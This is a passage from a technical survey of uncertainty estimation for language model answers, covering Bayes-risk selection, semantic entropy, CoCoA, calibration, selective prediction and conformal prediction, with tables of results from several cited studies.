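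Not every task benefited. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, four sets of weights from one training run scored 33.4 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, compared with 33.6 for a single model with ordinary training. For models trained from scratch, four sets of weights from one run did not consistently beat one set with the same amount of computation, while sets from separate runs did.

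The method can also pool outputs from unrelated models, because it needs only the outputs. On German-English translation, single models averaged 24.6 BLEU, a pool of two reached 26.7 and a pool of three reached 29.1. Each model contributed ten outputs, so larger pools also had more samples. The baseline is an average, so these figures don't show whether either pool beat its best model.

Daheim and colleagues also used expected similarity to decide which translations to keep. Averaging it over all the outputs worked slightly better than using only the chosen output's value. With one model, both measures worked well for random samples but failed for outputs from beam search, which are too alike for their agreement to be very informative.

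### The cost of comparisons

Comparing $N$ candidates with $M$ evidence samples takes $N \times M$ evaluations of the loss. If the same samples serve as both, the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of samples. For 256 samples, that means 32,640 evaluations if the loss is symmetric, or 65,536 if it isn't. This takes little compute when the loss measures word overlap, but a lot when a large language model has to judge every pair.

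Pooling outputs from several models increases the number of comparisons. Three models with ten outputs each need 900, while one model with ten outputs needs 100. Daheim and colleagues also tried comparing each output only with outputs from the same model, which takes 300 comparisons, but BLEU on the German-English task fell from 29.1 to 26.5.

Using fewer evidence samples can save a lot of computation. In experiments by Soetedjo and colleagues, selection with COMET reached a COMET score of 82.3 with four evidence samples and 83.1 with either 32 or 256, compared with 75.1 for the baseline. But when BLEU was the similarity measure, four evidence samples gave a BLEU score of 21.5, below the baseline's 23.2.

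For short answers, a system can compare clusters instead of samples and weight each cluster by its share. In the running example, this reduces the number of similarity scores from 45, one for each pair of samples, to three. For most structures, constructing an answer requires no pairwise comparisons, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of samples. However, converting text into a structure takes additional computation. For questions with several answers, Tomov and colleagues used a second language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to extract the members of each set.

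Another approach scores each candidate against a short list of possible situations instead of against the other candidates. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) applies this to a tutoring program when the right teaching strategy is uncertain. The program scores every candidate reply under each strategy, then averages each reply's scores, weighted by the strategies' probabilities. With 100 candidates and five strategies, this takes 500 evaluations, compared with 4,950 for scoring every pair of candidates.

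They also tested a cautious version that scores each reply under the plausible strategy least favourable to it and returns the reply with the highest score. This sometimes made the replies worse, because it favoured generic replies, which rarely score very badly under any strategy. Averaging over the strategies generally worked better.

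## Matching the uncertainty score to the returned answer

Bayes risk is specific to an answer, while semantic entropy describes the whole question. The difference matters when two selection rules return different answers. Suppose that voting on the ten samples in the running example returns "Paris" but separate greedy decoding returns "Versailles". (This can happen even if "Paris" is more probable as a complete answer, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time.) The entropy is 1.089 for both answers, even though only "Versailles" is correct.

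To test an uncertainty score, an evaluator labels each returned answer right or wrong, so the labels depend on the selection rule. Suppose the sampled answers to a question have high entropy, and voting returns a wrong answer but greedy decoding returns a right one. The question then raises the AUROC of the entropy if the evaluator labels the voted answer, and lowers it if the evaluator labels the greedy one.

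The effect can be large. In this invented test, ten questions have the same low entropy and ten have the same high entropy. AUROC counts each tied pair as half a correctly ranked pair.

| Returned answer | Right at low entropy | Right at high entropy | Accuracy | AUROC of the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% | 0.708 |
| From the top cluster | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 45% | 0.854 |

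Both rows have the same entropy values. The second rule gives users worse answers, but all its extra mistakes are on high-entropy questions, so the entropy appears to be a better score.

### Testing one entropy against two answers

Lamb and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They calculated entropy from ten samples and tested it against an answer from the most confident cluster and one from greedy decoding. The table shows AUROC for two of their seven confidence formulas, at the two temperatures the paper calls conventional and at the fitted temperature.

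| Dataset | Temperature | Count, top cluster | Count, greedy | Summed likelihood, top cluster | Summed likelihood, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.0 | 0.766 | 0.755 | 0.761 | 0.755 |
| TriviaQA | 0.5 | 0.834 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| TriviaQA | Fitted | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.865 | 0.844 |
| Natural Questions | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.691 | 0.689 |
| Natural Questions | 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.752 | 0.745 |
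| Natural Questions | Fitted | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.795 | 0.737 |
| SQuAD | 1.0 | 0.569 | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.595 |
| SQuAD | 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.653 | 0.655 | 0.653 |
| SQuAD | Fitted | 0.780 | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.717 |

At the conventional temperatures, the choice of answer changes AUROC by at most 0.021, and the largest difference favours the greedy answer. With fitted temperatures, across all seven formulas and three datasets, the top cluster has a higher AUROC than the greedy answer in 19 of 21 cases, an equal one in one case and a lower one in one case (summed likelihood on SQuAD).

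Lamb and colleagues conclude that choosing the answer from the confidence distribution gives better discrimination. They object that the older practice takes the answer from one distribution and the uncertainty from another. AUROC is higher with their rule, but this doesn't show that the rule returns better answers, and part of the difference may come from how the test was set up.

### Why the comparison is hard to interpret

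Changing the temperature doesn't change the greedy answer or its labels, so any change in the greedy columns must come from the entropy. The answer from the top cluster can change with the temperature, so a change in its columns can come from the entropy, the labels, or both.

On Natural Questions, the choice of labels makes a large difference. With greedy labels, moving from the row labelled 0.5 to the fitted temperature lowers AUROC for five of the seven formulas, and the largest gain is 0.009. With top-cluster labels, the same change raises AUROC for six of the seven, by up to 0.043. So most of the apparent gain from fitting the temperature on this dataset depends on returning different answers. On TriviaQA and SQuAD, AUROC also rises with greedy labels, so fitting the temperature improves the entropy itself there.

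A likely reason is the high fitted temperature on Natural Questions (2.41 for summed likelihood). If the model is unsure, its samples at this temperature may all differ in meaning, so the top cluster contains a single, very random output. The greedy answer could still be right. This would produce the pattern in the invented test, where extra mistakes on high-entropy questions raise AUROC.

The grading may also favour the top cluster, which counts as correct if any of up to four sampled members matches the reference, while the greedy answer is graded on a single wording. The grader compares text and accepts an answer that contains the reference, closely resembles it, or has a word-overlap F1 above 50%. If its errors were independent and it wrongly rejected 10% of correct wordings, it would reject a correct cluster with four different wordings only once in 10,000. If it also wrongly accepted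 5% of incorrect wordings, it would accept about 19% of incorrect clusters with four different wordings.

The number of extra chances also depends on entropy, because a cluster needs at least four samples to get all four chances, and large clusters are more common on low-entropy questions. The rule can therefore raise accuracy most where entropy is low, which increases AUROC. The same rule applied at the conventional temperatures, where the differences were small, but samples there probably repeated the same wording more often, so extra chances would have helped less.

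Lamb and colleagues list accuracy only for beam search, so their results don't show whether the top cluster or the greedy answer is right more often. With beam search, Qwen correctly answers 53.0% of the TriviaQA questions, 33.2% of Natural Questions and 94.4% of SQuAD.

The SQuAD results also depend on only about 112 wrong answers out of 2,000 (94.4% accuracy), so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The greedy answer's lead of 0.013 with summed likelihood could therefore be chance, but the top cluster's lead of 0.073 with counts is harder to explain that way. The paper's error bars are smaller because they measure variation between four runs on the same questions.

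A better test would grade one output from each rule and count the questions on which only one of them is right. Suppose only the top cluster's answer is right on 60 questions and only the greedy answer is right on 90. Greedy decoding is then more accurate, whatever the two AUROC values are. The two rules' labels differ only on these 150 questions, so these questions account for the entire difference in AUROC.

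### Keeping the returned answer fixed

An evaluator can remove the labelling problem by using every score to assess the same answer. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) tried this in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, with models that accept sound, images and video as well as text. They drew six answers per question from each of two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and MiniCPM-o 4.5, and grouped the answers by meaning.

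A separate embedding model turns each reasoning step into a vector. Smoothness is the average similarity between consecutive steps, and grounding is the similarity between the steps and the sound, images or video in the question. These scores and several others are used as vote weights, so an answer's confidence is its share of the total weight.

The main experiment returns the answer with the most votes and uses the weighted share only as a measure of confidence in that answer. A second experiment returns the answer with the highest weighted share, so the weights can also change the answer. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. The combined score uses a small labelled set to select or combine the individual scores.

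| Model | Plain vote share | Combined score, majority answer | Combined score, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.593 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| MiniCPM | 0.656 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

Letting the weights choose the answer didn't improve AUROC for either model. AURAC averages accuracy as a system rejects more of its uncertain answers, and with Gemini it was almost the same for the plain vote share (0.7281) and the weighted vote (0.7279).

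However, the weights probably changed few answers. With MiniCPM, all five individual scores have exactly the same AUROC and calibration error in both experiments, on every part of the benchmark. With Gemini, the same is true of two of the five. To overturn a vote of three to two, the minority's average weight would have to be 1.5 times the majority's, and scores based on similarities may rarely differ that much. The results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when confidence scores change the answer.

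### Ties in the fixed answer

In the main experiment, too, methods could return different answers to the same question, because each used its own score to break ties. With only six samples, ties occurred on 28.9% of Gemini's questions and 14.2% of MiniCPM's.

Ghinassi and colleagues also ran an analysis in which every method graded the identical answer, including on tied questions. These are the AUROC values for open-ended questions that combine sound and vision:

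| Model | Graded answer | Plain vote share | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Each method breaks its own ties | 0.633 | 0.688 |
| Gemini | Identical for every method | 0.638 | 0.644 |
| MiniCPM | Each method breaks its own ties | 0.678 | 0.653 |
| MiniCPM | Identical for every method | 0.693 | 0.727 |

When both methods score the same answer, smoothness loses most of its advantage over the vote share with Gemini, but goes from worse to better than the vote share with MiniCPM. The comparison is rough because this part of the benchmark has only about 200 test questions, and the identical-answer figures come from a single split of the data, while the others average 100 runs. But the changes are as large as the differences between the methods, so how a system breaks ties can affect which uncertainty score appears best.

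A stricter version of the analysis compared only questions whose majority answers had the same vote share. The vote share can't rank these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5. For Gemini's visual questions, the AUROC of the grounding score fell from 0.732 over all questions to 0.575 in this comparison. Most of its apparent discrimination therefore came from the vote share, which is part of the weighted score.

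### Changing the decoding strategy

Some uncertainty scores use only the token probabilities of the returned output, so the decoding strategy affects both the answer and its score. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compares nine strategies without random sampling, including greedy decoding and beam search, on three models trained on human preferences. The tasks were trivia questions, news summarization, German-English translation and programming problems.

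They used two scores, the negative log-likelihood of the whole output and the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the output. Neither groups answers by meaning. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for two of the models, averaged over seven combinations of task and quality measure and multiplied by 100. Higher values are better, and negative values mean the score ranks worse outputs as more certain.

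| Model | Score | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | Negative log-likelihood | 23.60 | 13.96 | 24.01 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | Mean token entropy | 22.36 | 4.15 | 23.44 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | Negative log-likelihood | 30.45 | 26.53 | 31.43 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | Mean token entropy | 26.82 | 22.54 | 28.14 |

Contrastive search chooses among the most probable tokens but penalises those whose internal representations are too similar to earlier ones, which reduces repetition. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that this helps because repetition makes language models overconfident. In Llama3's summaries, 99.1% of the two-word sequences in an output were distinct with contrastive search, compared with 94.1% with greedy decoding.

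The gain over greedy decoding is small, at 0.4 to 1.3 points, and doesn't hold for every task. On TriviaQA with the log-likelihood score, contrastive search was slightly better than greedy decoding for Zephyr (65.22 against 64.85) but worse for Llama3 (16.89 against 20.80). The result for the third model, Llama2-7B-Chat, is unclear. With the log-likelihood score, its printed average is higher for contrastive search than for greedy decoding (21.55 against 20.95), but the seven printed results average 24.5 for contrastive search and 24.6 for greedy decoding.

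These scores did worst on programming, where nearly all the ratios were negative, so programs scored as more certain tended to be worse. The benefits of the different strategies also sometimes changed for models trained on example answers but not on human preferences.

Some decoding strategies change the probabilities so much that uncertainty scores based on them lose their usual meaning. Llama2's average negative log-likelihood on TriviaQA was 8.43 with greedy decoding and 1,751.65 with diverse beam search, which penalises beams for being similar. With SLED, another decoding strategy, it was −1,720.95. A negative value is impossible with valid probabilities, which never exceed 1. A developer can avoid this problem by running the finished text through the model again and calculating its probability without the strategy's changes.

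These results show that replacing greedy decoding with beam search can weaken a score based on the output's own probabilities. A comparison of such scores should therefore use one decoding strategy throughout, or calculate every probability in the same way. The results don't show that beam search makes semantic entropy worse, since semantic entropy comes from separate random samples.

### Question-level and answer-level scores

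A question-level score, such as semantic entropy or the number of clusters, is the same whichever answer the system returns. An answer-level score can differ between answers to the same question. Examples include an answer's cluster share, its likelihood, the model's own rating of it, and its Bayes risk.

Question-level scores can identify difficult questions, but all answers to the same question tie, so their within-question discrimination is no better than chance.

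An answer-level score can also show when a separately decoded answer has little support among the samples. The system finds the answer's share by checking whether the answer and each cluster's representative entail each other. In the running example, a greedy answer of "Versailles" matches a cluster with three of the ten samples, so its share is 0.3. A greedy answer of "Trianon" would match none of the clusters, so its share would be 0. The entropy would be 1.089 in both cases.

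Answer-level scores aren't always better than question-level scores. Ghinassi and colleagues found that, for Gemini on audio questions, the majority answer's vote share had an AUROC of 0.451, which is worse than chance. A question-level score, the average distance of the six answer embeddings from their centre, reached 0.665. Agreement between samples was misleading for that model and type of question.

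### CoCoA

CoCoA combines the returned answer's own probability with its similarity to the samples. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, define the uncertainty of an answer $a$ as

$$U(a) = u(a)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(a, s_j)\big),$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the samples and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. The average is the answer's disagreement with the samples, which is its Bayes risk if the loss is one minus similarity. The first factor, $u(a)$, measures how improbable the answer is under the model. It can be $1 - p(a \mid x)$, the negative log-likelihood $-\ln p(a \mid x)$, or the latter divided by the number of tokens. Another version uses the mean token entropy.

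In the running example, the disagreement is 0.51 for "Paris", 0.38 for "Versailles" and 0.42 for "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles". As before, suppose these answers have one, three and eight tokens, and length-normalised likelihoods of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.60, respectively.

| Answer | Disagreement | Negative log-likelihood | CoCoA | Negative log-likelihood per token | CoCoA per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
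| "Paris" | 0.51 | 0.799 | 0.407 | 0.799 | 0.407 |
| "Versailles" | 0.38 | 1.070 | 0.407 | 0.357 | 0.136 |
| "the Hall of Mirrors at Versailles" | 0.42 | 4.087 | 1.716 | 0.511 | 0.215 |

With the total log-likelihood, "Paris" and "Versailles" have the same uncertainty to three decimal places, because "Paris" is more probable as a complete output but "Versailles" agrees better with the samples. Dividing by length makes "Versailles" the least uncertain answer by a wide margin, but it also brings back the problem that easily predicted extra tokens make an answer look more certain.

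Because the formula multiplies the two factors, either one can make the uncertainty small. If all the samples agree with the answer, the uncertainty is zero even if the answer's wording is improbable. This is useful when an answer has many possible wordings, but, as with Bayes risk, the answer may still be false. When $u(a)$ is a log-likelihood, the result isn't on a probability scale and needs to be converted before it can be compared with accuracy.

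### Applying CoCoA to different outputs

The formula can score any output for which the model can calculate a probability:

- For a greedy answer, the system compares the answer with separate random samples.
- For a random sample, it can compare that sample with the others.
- For the most probable sample, it first selects the sample with the highest likelihood, then scores it in the same way.
- For a beam-search answer, it can use random samples for the comparison and calculate $u(a)$ from the model's original probabilities.

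If the returned answer is one of the samples, its similarity of 1 to itself makes it look better supported. With ten samples, a sampled answer unlike the other nine has a disagreement of 0.9, while a separately decoded answer unlike all ten has a disagreement of 1. In the running example, leaving out the comparison of "Paris" with itself raises its disagreement from 0.51 to 0.57. A system that uses both kinds of answer should leave out self-comparisons so that the scores are comparable.

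$u(a)$ also depends on the temperature used to calculate it. In the three-token example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a negative log-likelihood of 0.41 at temperature 1 but only 0.00005 at 0.1. If a system decodes an answer at 0.1 and calculates its probability at the same temperature, $u(a)$, and therefore CoCoA, can be close to zero even when the model is uncertain. Calculating the probability at temperature 1 avoids this.

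### Results for greedy answers

An earlier version of the paper reports prediction rejection ratios for greedy answers from three models. The question-answering figures are averages over several datasets, including TriviaQA, CoQA, GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU. The last column is for a score that combines the negative log-likelihood with disagreement.

| Task | Model | Semantic entropy | Negative log-likelihood | CoCoA |
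|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Llama | 0.356 | 0.409 | 0.451 |
| Question answering | Mistral | 0.423 | 0.475 | 0.509 |
| Question answering | Falcon | 0.439 | 0.475 | 0.511 |
| Translation | Llama | 0.343 | 0.399 | 0.519 |
| Translation | Mistral | 0.327 | 0.383 | 0.497 |
| Translation | Falcon | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.505 |
| Summaries | Llama | 0.033 | 0.328 | 0.378 |
| Summaries | Mistral | 0.008 | 0.287 | 0.330 |
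| Summaries | Falcon | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.257 |

The negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer beats semantic entropy in all nine rows, although it requires no additional samples. Adding disagreement improves it in every row, most of all for translation. Every score in a row is evaluated on the same greedy answers, so the difference can't come from different labels.

Semantic entropy probably does poorly on summaries because nearly every sample forms its own cluster, so the entropy is high for every article. Graded similarity avoids this problem, but its advantage is less certain for short answers, since CoCoA was slightly worse than semantic entropy in Tomov and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA.

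Vashurin and colleagues also tested two variants of the formula, and both worked less well than the original. The first added the two factors instead of multiplying them. It may have done worse because the negative log-likelihood of a long output can be in the tens while disagreement never exceeds 1, so disagreement would have little effect on the sum. The second used the average disagreement between all pairs of samples, which is the same for every answer to a question, in place of the answer's own disagreement.

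### The quality of the scored answer

A better uncertainty score doesn't make the returned answer more accurate. The same version of the paper compares four ways of choosing an output without a vote, and the differences between them are much larger on mathematics (GSM8K) than on trivia (TriviaQA). The GSM8K figures are accuracy, and the TriviaQA figures are AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the reference answer.

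| Dataset | Model | Greedy | Random sample | Sample with highest total probability | Sample with highest length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.686 | 0.625 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.743 | 0.655 | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| TriviaQA | Falcon | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 0.548 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.432 |
| GSM8K | Mistral | 0.382 | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.290 |
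| GSM8K | Falcon | 0.776 | 0.313 | 0.205 | 0.593 |

On TriviaQA, choosing the most probable sample is about as good as greedy decoding. On GSM8K it is much worse, and for Falcon it is even worse than choosing at random. Total probability falls with every extra token, so this rule probably favours outputs that leave out steps of the reasoning. Length normalisation recovers some of the lost accuracy, but greedy decoding is still at least nine percentage points more accurate for every model.

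### Predicting disagreement from a single output

CoCoA normally needs random samples even when the system returns a greedy answer. A variant, CoCoA Light, requires less computation because it uses samples only during training. For each training question, the developer generates a greedy answer and several samples, and calculates how much the greedy answer disagrees with the samples. The developer then trains a small additional model to predict that disagreement from the language model's internal representation of the greedy answer. For a new question, the system generates only the greedy answer and multiplies its $u(a)$ by the predicted disagreement.

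The training questions don't need reference answers, because the method is trained to predict disagreement, not correctness. Vashurin and colleagues report that it performs almost as well as the version that draws samples. The method needs access to internal representations, and its predictions may be less reliable on questions unlike those in training. It also produces no alternative answers to choose from, so it suits a system that will return the greedy answer anyway.

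## Deciding when to return no answer

In selective prediction, a system uses the confidence score of its chosen answer to decide whether to return that answer. If "Paris" wins the running example with only four votes in ten, the user may be better off with a message that the system is unsure. An empty answer set already signals this for lists, but a threshold on the score works for any kind of answer.

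### Accuracy and the share withheld

The developer picks a threshold $t$, and the system returns an answer only if its confidence is at least $t$. The rejection rate is the share of questions that get no answer. Selective accuracy is the share of returned answers that are right:

$$A(t) = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,\mathbb{1}(c_i \ge t)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(c_i \ge t)},$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of the answer to question $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

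In this invented test of ten questions, confidence is the share of a question's ten samples that fall in the winning cluster. The question with a confidence of 0.4 is the running example. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence.

| Confidence | Answer | Share withheld | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Right | 90% | 100% |
| 0.9 | Right | 80% | 100% |
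| 0.8 | Wrong | 70% | 67% |
| 0.7 | Right | 60% | 75% |
| 0.6 | Right | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Right | 40% | 83% |
| 0.4 | Wrong | 30% | 71% |
| 0.3 | Right | 20% | 75% |
| 0.2 | Wrong | 10% | 67% |
| 0.1 | Wrong | 0% | 60% |

A threshold of 0.5 raises accuracy from 60% to 83%. It withholds three wrong answers, including "Paris", and one right answer. Raising the threshold further lowers accuracy at first, because the wrong answer at 0.8 is still returned while right answers are withheld.

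A perfect ranking would put all six right answers at the top, so accuracy on the returned answers would reach 100% after the system withheld the other four. In general, if a model is right on a share $a$ of questions, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy once the system withholds a share $1-a$ of the answers. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the accuracy curve stays flat at $a$ on average.

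### Selective accuracy on three datasets

Lamb and colleagues drew these curves for Qwen, using the count, summed-likelihood, Bayesian and Gibbs measures. They published graphs without exact figures. On SQuAD, the fitted temperature raises accuracy noticeably even when the system withholds few answers. On TriviaQA, it mainly helps when the system withholds many. On Natural Questions, the Bayesian and Gibbs curves start lower because those measures choose the right answer less often, but with a fitted temperature, accuracy rises faster once the system starts withholding answers.

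Overall accuracy probably explains the early gain on SQuAD. Qwen answers about 94% of the SQuAD questions correctly, so with a perfect ranking, withholding about 6% of the answers would remove every error. The figure is 47% on TriviaQA and 67% on Natural Questions. At high rejection rates on TriviaQA, the remaining answers are those on which nearly all samples agree. At a low temperature, many of them tie at a share of 1, meaning that all samples agree, so no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A higher temperature breaks some of these ties, which may be why the gain on TriviaQA comes late.

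Developers should compare curves at the same rejection rate, because a steeper curve isn't necessarily better. A curve that climbs from 25% to 60% is steeper than one that climbs from 33% to 60% over the same range, but it may never be higher. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't measure calibration, although Lamb and colleagues also take the steeper rise as a sign that confidence matches correctness more closely.

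### Reading a share as a probability

If "Paris" has four of ten samples, it would be convenient to say that it has a 40% chance of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests when this is justified. For each question, the study draws 50 samples at temperature 1 and groups them by meaning. The semantic confidence is the share of the most frequent meaning, which is the one that voting settles on as samples accumulate. A model is semantically calibrated if, for every value $q$,

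$$P(\text{the top meaning is right} \mid \text{its share is } q) = q.$$

Nobody trains models for this directly, so the study proposes a mechanism. Suppose that on each question in a group, a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Multiplying the probability of every output with that meaning by 0.643, then rescaling all probabilities to a total of 1, lowers the share to 60%. It also lowers the average loss, the negative log-probability of the correct text, by 0.023 per question. Training on text minimises this loss, so it should already have removed an error this easy to correct.

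However, the model writes one token at a time, so it can apply this correction only if it can estimate, from the question alone, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. It doesn't need to identify the correct meaning. This estimate is easy for a question about a capital city, but for a long calculation the model usually can't predict its answer until it has done the calculation.

The study proves that calibration is perfect if and only if no such correction remains. The claim that training removes every easily learned error has only partial theoretical support, so the argument relies heavily on experiments. These include more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K, TriviaQA, competition mathematics problems and SimpleQA, which contains difficult factual questions.

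Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence, even if they had fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests that the training method is the cause. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version that also received preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer.

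Step-by-step reasoning made models miscalibrated on mathematics problems. Base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most frequent answer was almost always right but often led the other answers by only a small margin. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems.

In a further test, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict the distribution of each model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Models that learned to do this well also tended to be better calibrated, which supports the mechanism.

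For a base model giving short answers at temperature 1, a share of 0.4 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the answer is right, at least when averaged over similar questions. Most assistants are instruction-tuned and many reason before answering, so their shares need checking against actual accuracy. The mechanism also assumes that questions resemble those in the training text. According to the study, it should fail on TruthfulQA, for example, because that test collects common misconceptions.

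### Good rankings and untrustworthy thresholds

Choosing an answer and withholding a fixed share of answers both depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every cluster's score would ruin calibration, but the system would still choose the same cluster for each question and withhold the same lowest-scoring fifth of its answers.

Calibration matters when the developer chooses the threshold by treating the score as a probability. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and no answer earns nothing. Returning an answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - 3(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.75. If the scores are calibrated, the developer can set $t = 0.75$ without testing different thresholds. But if the model is overconfident, and answers with score $c$ are right with probability $c^2$, an answer with a score of 0.75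 is right only 56% of the time, and returning it loses 0.75 points on average. The threshold should then be about 0.87, where $c^2$ reaches 0.75.

A developer could detect the error by testing on questions with known answers, then move the threshold or recalibrate the scores, for instance by temperature scaling. Either fix works only while the relation between score and accuracy stays the same. The instruction-tuned models above were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems, so a single threshold would withhold too many right answers to easy problems and return too many wrong answers to hard ones. Mixing easy and hard questions also makes the ranking of answers by score less accurate.

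### Confident errors

A threshold also fails when a wrong answer has a high score. Simhi and colleagues collected such errors for *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* in three steps:

1. They asked each question six times in a plain format, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly every time.
2. They asked these questions again after a longer introduction, either in a child's voice or about two students called Alice and Bob, with deliberate spelling mistakes. They recorded the wrong greedy answers.
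3. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each, they chose the threshold that minimised the number of certain wrong answers plus uncertain right ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the threshold. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 56 prompts that were more natural, such as ordinary requests for help, and found 9% to 43%. These percentages are for the base model Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

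| Certainty measure | Base, TriviaQA | Base, Natural Questions | Instruction-tuned, TriviaQA | Instruction-tuned, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6 | 39.6 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1 | 42.1 | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2 | 20.0 | 22.8 | 31.2 |

The instruction-tuned model makes more of its errors with certainty than the base model does when certainty is measured by semantic entropy. The two token measures give the opposite result on Natural Questions, partly because each model has its own threshold. The difference is clearer in the raw probabilities. In the earlier paper's test with the child's voice, about 20% of the base model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's had one of at least 0.9.

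These percentages are shares of wrong answers, not of all questions. With a selection of the natural prompts, the three base models in *HACK* gave wrong answers to 4% to 11% of the questions they had answered correctly six times. Confident errors of this kind would therefore affect at most about 5% of those questions. They matter because they remain after the threshold has removed the doubtful answers.

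The confident errors also overlap across prompts more than expected by chance. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, Llama's confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 25.7%, compared with 5.1% for random subsets of its errors. Most did not recur under another prompt, so sampling with several wordings of the question might expose some, though neither paper tests this. In the *HACK* experiments, probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, worked better than certainty thresholds or prompts asking the model to check itself. Probes require access to those activations and labelled examples of errors.

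### Answers that no sample contains

Reweighting the samples can't recover an answer that none of them contains, because a meaning that no sample expresses has no cluster to weight. Combining samples into a new set or number can sometimes produce an answer that none of them gave, but it can't supply a name that appears in none of them.

In the knowledge check in *HACK*, all six of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs were right on 66.0% of TriviaQA questions, none was right on 30.6%, and some but not all were right on 3.4%. Any rule that picks one of the six is therefore between 66.0% and 69.4% accurate. On Natural Questions, none of the six was right on 60% to 64% of questions, depending on the model, and some but not all were right on about 5%.

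The room for improvement looks smaller with only six outputs at a temperature of 0.5 than it would with more varied samples. Drawing more samples helps slowly. If the right answer has a probability of 0.05, ten samples miss it 60% of the time and 50 samples miss it 8% of the time. Even when the right answer appears, it will usually have too few votes to win. For many of these questions, returning no answer is the best the system can do with its samples.

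### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from questions with known answers and returns a set of answers instead of one. The aim is for the set to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whether or not the model's own probabilities are calibrated. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, adapts it to clusters of sampled answers. Without some refinements, the procedure is as follows:

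1. For each labelled question, have the model write five rewordings or clarifications and answer each one ten times. Group the 50 answers by meaning and sort the clusters from largest to smallest.
2. Give the question a score equal to the total share of the clusters ahead of the right one. The score is 0 if the largest cluster is right, and 1 if no cluster is.
3. Sort the scores of all $L$ labelled questions and take the one at rank $\lceil 0.9(L+1)\rceil$ as the threshold. With 99 questions, this is the 90th smallest score.
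4. For a new question, return every cluster whose preceding clusters have a total share no greater than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.5 and "Versailles" placed second, the running example would return "Paris" and "Versailles". No answer comes before "Paris", and the share before "Versailles" is 0.4. The Hall of Mirrors answer is left out because the total share before it is 0.7, which is above the threshold.

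The guarantee assumes that the new question and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they were all drawn from the same source. A system calibrated on trivia therefore has no guarantee for medical questions. The 90% is an average over all questions, so if a developer returns an answer only when the set contains a single meaning, those answers might be right less than 90% of the time.

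Open-ended answers have a further limit because the set can contain only meanings that the model sampled. Azizi calls a question matchable if one of the sampled clusters matches the reference answer. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can't exceed the share of matchable questions. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with a target of 0.9. PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects, and AmbigQA and AmbigInst contain ambiguous requests.

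| Dataset | Matchable questions | Coverage | Average number of meanings in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.811 | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.20 |
| SimpleQA | 0.367 | 0.367 | 1.77 |
| PopQA | 0.533 | 0.533 | 1.74 |
| AmbigQA | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.30 |
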